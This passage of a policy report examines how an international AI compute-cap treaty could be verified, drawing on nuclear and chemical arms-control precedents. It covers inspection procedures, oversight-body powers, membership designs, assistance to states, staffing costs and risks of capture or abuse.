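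All ten clauses in the database that forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar surveillance came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that an AI treaty with more parties should also protect such surveillance. A ban on concealment would help with undeclared sites, because hiding a data centre's cooling equipment inside an unrelated factory would itself be a violation.

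*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) warns that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks inside a state to check that civilian work remains civilian, while arms control treaties let states check each other's weapons against an agreed limit. A compute cap would require both, since states would check each other's compliance largely by looking at civilian data centres.

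Panda and McKeon also call definitions annoying but critical. New START shows why a crude definition can be useful. It counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although some could carry up to twenty nuclear weapons. Bombers did not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so inspectors would have had little to count. An AI treaty could similarly count every chip-hour of training as if the chip had run at its peak speed. That would put a typical run at about two and a half times its actual computation. The parties would have to adjust the cap to compensate, but they would not need to argue about whether the chips had achieved 40% or 50% of their peak.

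Another of their lessons is to avoid planning around the worst case, though this becomes harder as the stakes rise. During the debate over the INF Treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze proposed a practical standard under which the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. This standard would let AI negotiators accept some uncertainty about a cluster of seventeen chips. But they would still have to decide how much hidden training is significant, and scientists don't yet know.

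Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work early, even when an agreement looks unlikely. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The disagreement was partly about geology. Shock waves travelled more efficiently through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force two years later. An American inspector who estimated training on Huawei chips from the power use of H100s could make a similar mistake. The two sides could correct it by measuring a known training run on each type of chip.

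## What would the oversight body do, and whom would it assist?

An oversight body has to read the declarations, compare them with other evidence and decide what to do when the two don't match. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, international staff at a Coalition Technical Body do the reading and comparing, under a Director-General who may serve two four-year terms. An Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its only members, makes the decisions that have political consequences.

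### One declaration, from receipt to finding

Suppose the operator in the sample declaration, with 1,000 H100s and one planned run just under the cap, is in France. The French authorities send its declaration to the technical body, whose staff check that every field is filled in. The staff need the power to return incomplete forms, because otherwise a state could meet every deadline by submitting blank ones.

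The staff then look for anything the declaration leaves out. The operator reports receiving 200 chips since the last update, but the German site that sent them reports sending 240. An auditor can find this gap without knowing anything about AI, as long as both states have to file their registers with the same body.

Meanwhile, engineers review the planned run. If the chips achieve 50% of their peak speed instead of the 40% the operator assumed, the run would exceed the cap after about 23 days, five days before it was due to finish. Someone who has managed large training runs would notice this and approve the run only if it stopped after a fixed number of training steps.

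Inspectors visit the French site to look for the 40 missing chips. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. At the site, they count the declared 1,000 chips, so the missing ones must be somewhere else. If all 40 H100s are in one place, they could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need about two years to reach the cap.

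The technical body should therefore keep its first finding narrow. It can report that 240 chips left Germany and 200 arrived at the declared site, but not that France is hiding a cluster. France then has five days to explain. The operator says that the other 40 chips arrived faulty and went straight to a repair firm in Lyon. Inspectors go to Lyon and compare the chips' serial numbers with the German register.

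If the numbers match, the explanation is true, but the operator has still broken two rules by moving chips without approval and leaving faulty chips out of its register. A corrected register and a warning would be enough. If the repair firm has no record of the chips, the technical body refers the case to the council.

| Step | Legal power the body needs | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | To reject incomplete forms | Record-keeping |
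| Completeness check | To demand registers and sales records from other states and companies | Auditing, customs |
| Technical review | To read code and data, set conditions and withhold approval | Large-scale training |
| Inspection | To enter, count chips, take measurements and question staff | Chip hardware, interviewing, languages |
| Finding | To circulate the facts without the inspected state's consent | Law, statistics |
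| Reply | To check the explanation at other sites | The same, plus a reviewer new to the case |
| Referral | To put the case on the council's agenda | Diplomacy |

### What the council can do with a finding

If the council decides that France has violated the agreement, it can impose extra monitoring, make France give up AI chips or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on a project to military strikes on its hardware. A state with credible evidence may take such action without waiting for the council. That state must say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

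The council could also order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, for example in France. France would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. France couldn't veto the inspection, but it would have a say in who the inspectors were. It could use this to delay the inspection, so the technical body would keep lists of inspectors the parties had already approved.

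These powers are much weaker against the council's own members. Challenge inspections and other active decisions require consensus, so the United States would have to vote for an inspection of a suspected warehouse in Nevada. Read literally, the rule also prevents the council from finding the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. A better rule for an AI treaty would give the United States and China a fixed number of inspections that the other couldn't refuse, as New START did for the United States and Russia.

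The veto does less harm than it could, because the technical body must pass all its information to both governments, and each makes its own assessment. The United States could conclude that China was cheating and respond without a vote. But other countries might not believe an American accusation, and a factual report from international staff would be harder to dismiss. The Director-General may publish details of model tests if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Negotiators should set a much lower threshold for publishing the basic facts of a missing shipment.

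### Who holds the powers in each design

Scholefield and colleagues would leave most of the work to national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with permanent monitoring. Their proposal is a short outline that does not specify many of the organisation's powers.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Alva Myrdal Centre proposal |
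|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China | Many states |
| Who decides | Two-member council, by consensus | National institutes set the threshold and judge the risk | Not specified |
| Access | Continuous at declared sites | Institutes examine models; inspectors visit sites | Monitoring network, then visits |
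| Power to stop a run | Technical body can order a pause | The state must ensure a pause if institutes find the risk unacceptable | Not specified |
| Confidentiality | Protected, but the United States and China see everything | Public bodies do the tests that need the deepest access | Not specified |
| Enforcement | Loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Left to each state | Not specified |

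The conditional treaty could start soonest because several of the institutes already exist and have worked together. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The treaty's weakness is that a country's own institute may be the only one with enough access to test its models thoroughly. Other states would have to accept that institute's results, even though its government might badly want the models to pass. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out the site inspections to reduce suspicion, but the pause would still depend on that country's government.

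The Alva Myrdal Centre's proposed network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Unusual readings would automatically trigger inspections. The network is modelled on the organisation that monitors nuclear tests through 337 facilities. An underground explosion sends shock waves across borders even if the state responsible doesn't cooperate, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so the network would depend heavily on data from the states and companies it was checking.

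The triggers would also need a step between an alarm and an inspection. Even the better power test would raise one false alarm every two days across 500 sites, and sending a team each time would be wasteful. The operator could instead be required to hand over its records within a day of an alarm, with a team visiting only if the records didn't explain the reading.

All three designs focus on how developers build models. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that both the development and the deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Checking deployment would add greatly to an oversight body's work, because a model that takes a month to train may be used for years.

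### Two members or nearly two hundred

A bilateral agreement would be quicker to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and had begun inspections by July 1988. The multilateral Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect more than four years later. Two parties could also negotiate over the specific things each fears from the other.

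Countries outside the agreement could keep training AI models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China alone would last until the next most advanced developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Companies could also move chips and staff to one of these countries.

A treaty with many members could not rely on states inspecting each other. If each of 191 members, the number in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspected every other, they would need 191 × 190, or 36,290, inspection arrangements. A shared inspectorate would need only 191, one for each member, and its findings would be less open to the charge that a rival invented them.

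Wide membership makes agreement slower, and under a consensus rule a single state can block it. *AI needs trust* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how this happened to the treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 1996 Australia got around the deadlock by taking the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote. But a vote can't make a state ratify a treaty, and thirty years later the test ban is still not in force, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

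One compromise is a framework convention, such as the United Nations climate convention, in which many states first agree on general duties and negotiate the details later in separate protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report advice that the convention should list the planned protocols and their timetables from the start, because the general duties may otherwise never become specific. While the wider talks on a compute cap continued, the United States and China could test the inspection methods on each other.

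Scher and colleagues describe a similar sequence as one possible path. It begins with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Confidential disclosures come next, then trials of verification, and finally the full agreement. They expect the two governments could bring in nearly all other countries through their geopolitical influence and lead in AI, with access to AI infrastructure as an added incentive.

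Taiwan needs a special arrangement whichever countries join, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China does not accept it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### Help for states that want to comply

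Many governments would join without knowing how many AI chips they have. A country with two university clusters and one commercial data centre probably has no official who could fill in the register, and the MIRI deadline is 120 days. If the oversight body didn't help, it would receive many late or mistaken reports and have trouble telling them from dishonest ones.

The inventory is the easiest place to start, because manufacturers' sales records list many of the chips. The oversight body could also use those records to measure how thorough the search was. Suppose it knows the serial numbers of 400 chips shipped to a country. It gives the national authority 200 of the numbers as a starting point and withholds the other 200. If the finished inventory contains only 150 of the withheld numbers, the authority has probably missed about a quarter of the chips it had to find by itself, and the body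 can send people to help look for them.

The country also needs laws that oblige companies to report, let foreign inspectors in and punish false statements. Passing them can take longer than compiling the inventory. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but the United States did not pass its implementing law until 1998. More than 25 years after the convention took effect, dozens of members still lacked complete legislation, even though the OPCW helps states draft it. An AI oversight body should publish a model law before the treaty takes effect, so that parliaments can adapt it instead of spending the 120 days drafting their own.

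Someone then has to apply the law, and Australia's safeguards office is a good example of a national authority. It regulates the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and works with universities on new verification methods. Australia also announced an AI safety institute in December 2025. The Lowy Institute points out that the safeguards office covers only nuclear and chemical verification, while the AI institute has no explicit verification mandate. The two could develop expertise in AI verification together. A smaller country might share a regional institute with its neighbours, an idea that Scholefield and colleagues mention for testing models.

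The nuclear and chemical agencies already offer much of this help. The IAEA aims to raise more than €90 million a year for its technical cooperation fund, but most of the money supports work such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. A more relevant example is COMPASS, which the IAEA started in 2020 to strengthen the national authorities that report to it. COMPASS offers legal advice, training, equipment and visiting experts, and began with seven states, including Jordan, Malaysia and Rwanda. The OPCW, which has roughly €80 million a year for all its work, opened a laboratory and training centre near The Hague in 2023, at a building cost of about €34 million.

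An AI oversight body could train inspectors from many countries at a similar centre, where they would practise on real servers, some with altered serial numbers. It would also have to help small states protect the information they collect. A national register with the address of every cluster would be useful to thieves and foreign spies, and a ministry with ordinary office computers might not keep it secret for long. The body could supply encrypted machines and let the ministry keep the complete register offline.

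The oversight body might also assist people who lose their work. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs, so they would be less tempted to sell their skills. If a treaty banned some AI research, a similar programme could pay researchers to work on medical models or verification. Such a programme would be expensive, given what AI companies pay.

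This assistance makes honest reports more accurate. It also makes the remaining errors more informative, since a state that has had training, software and a visiting expert can't easily blame an unreported building on inexperience. But a government that asks for help may still be cheating. In the inventory test, it could find all 400 chips that appear in the sales records, get a perfect score and leave out 1,000 smuggled ones. Training might even help it cheat by showing officials what inspectors look for, and so what to hide. The oversight body should therefore keep its assistance staff apart from its inspectors, and neither group should treat a state's cooperation with the other as evidence of compliance.

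### Inspectors, computers and money

The number of inspectors needed depends mostly on how often they are on site. The estimates below are for 500 monitored sites. They assume that an inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and training, and can spend 100 days a year on short visits.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A three-day visit by two people every quarter | 120 | $30 million |
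| Two residents at each site in working hours | 1,000 | $250 million |
| Two residents on duty day and night | 5,000 | $1.25 billion |

The OPCW operates with about 100 inspectors, close to the smallest of these figures. The middle arrangement resembles the one at American nuclear power stations, where the national regulator has two resident inspectors at each plant. For AI, one could be American and the other Chinese. A site with 100,000 chips would need people or reliable instruments at all hours, while a site with 50 chips would hardly justify a resident inspector.

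Technical reviewers would cost more per person because AI companies also want to hire them. A hundred of them at $500,000 each would add $50 million. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, and according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it already loses experienced people as a result. With the same limit, an inspectorate of 1,000 would have to replace at least 140 people a year, so an AI oversight body would do better without a limit on service.

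Re-execution is affordable. If it takes 3% as much computation as each original run, as in the earlier example, the body needs three chips for every hundred that work full time on declared training. Checking 1,000 runs a year of the size in the French example would take about 2,300 H100s. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $69 million, and the building and network would be extra. The cost would rise if inspectors also re-ran a sample of chatbot conversations or needed several types of chip.

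With two resident inspectors per site, the inspectors, reviewers and computers would cost roughly $320 million a year, assuming the computers' chips last four years. Offices, cameras and assistance would cost extra. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on nuclear safeguards, and Australia's AI institute has A$29.9 million for four years, enough for about 20 inspectors at the rate assumed here. But $320 million is about 0.05% of what 20 million AI chips would cost at $30,000 each.

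Time may constrain the body more than money. It could hire auditors and start on the registers within months, but training 1,000 inspectors would probably take a few years. Verification hardware might eventually replace some of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that optimists expect this hardware to reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it will never work between rival states. An oversight body that opened soon would have to plan on using human inspectors.

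### Capture, delay and abuse

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would appoint the Director-General, pay the whole budget and be able to veto the technical body's decisions. They could also amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. A country such as Brazil would have to accept inspections under rules it had no vote on.

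Scher and colleagues reply that the two countries will dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They allow for more members, and negotiators would probably have to add some. Negotiators should also drop the funding rule, because with only two contributors, a dispute with either over dues could halt inspections everywhere. If all members paid according to their wealth, no single government could close the body by withholding its share.

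The inspectors could also come from more countries. The Lowy Institute argues that a state with frontier laboratories might be lenient with its own companies or use inspections to spy on foreign ones. Australia has no such laboratories to favour, but China would be unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. A mixed team could include inspectors from a state that China trusted more.

Slow decisions are a danger even with two members. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain, and if the council then orders an inspection, the state has another day to open the site. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. Even if the council decided at once, six days could pass, enough for about 4,800 H100s to complete a run at the cap. The council needs a deadline of hours, and the accused state should have to preserve its logs as soon as it receives the complaint.

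The draft allows faster action when the rules themselves need changing. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can lower the cap or widen the research restrictions immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This would let the body respond to a sudden improvement in training methods. But a company could lose a month's work if the change was a mistake, so the rules should provide for compensation.

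Governments could also abuse the monitoring, for example by using a list of AI researchers and their employers to watch their critics. Scher and colleagues accept that such powers could serve authoritarian ends but think the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That danger is a reason to accept some monitoring, but researchers would still need protection from governments that misuse the list. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

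The proposal would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews by foreign inspectors to prevent misconduct. This safeguard could backfire, because a researcher who knew about a secret project would be unlikely to mention it with an official from that state in the room. Only states can use the draft's dispute procedure, so a researcher or company with a complaint about the inspectors would have to persuade a government to take it up. An independent complaints office would be cheap to add.

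A finding may also have no consequences, as happened for years with Syria's chemical weapons. An AI oversight body would have more leverage over most countries because they depend on imported chips. If France refused to account for its 40 missing chips, the council could block new deliveries, and France's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Such a ban would be less of a threat to China, which is building its own chip industry, and to the United States, which dominates chip design. The main penalty for either country would be that the other stopped complying too.
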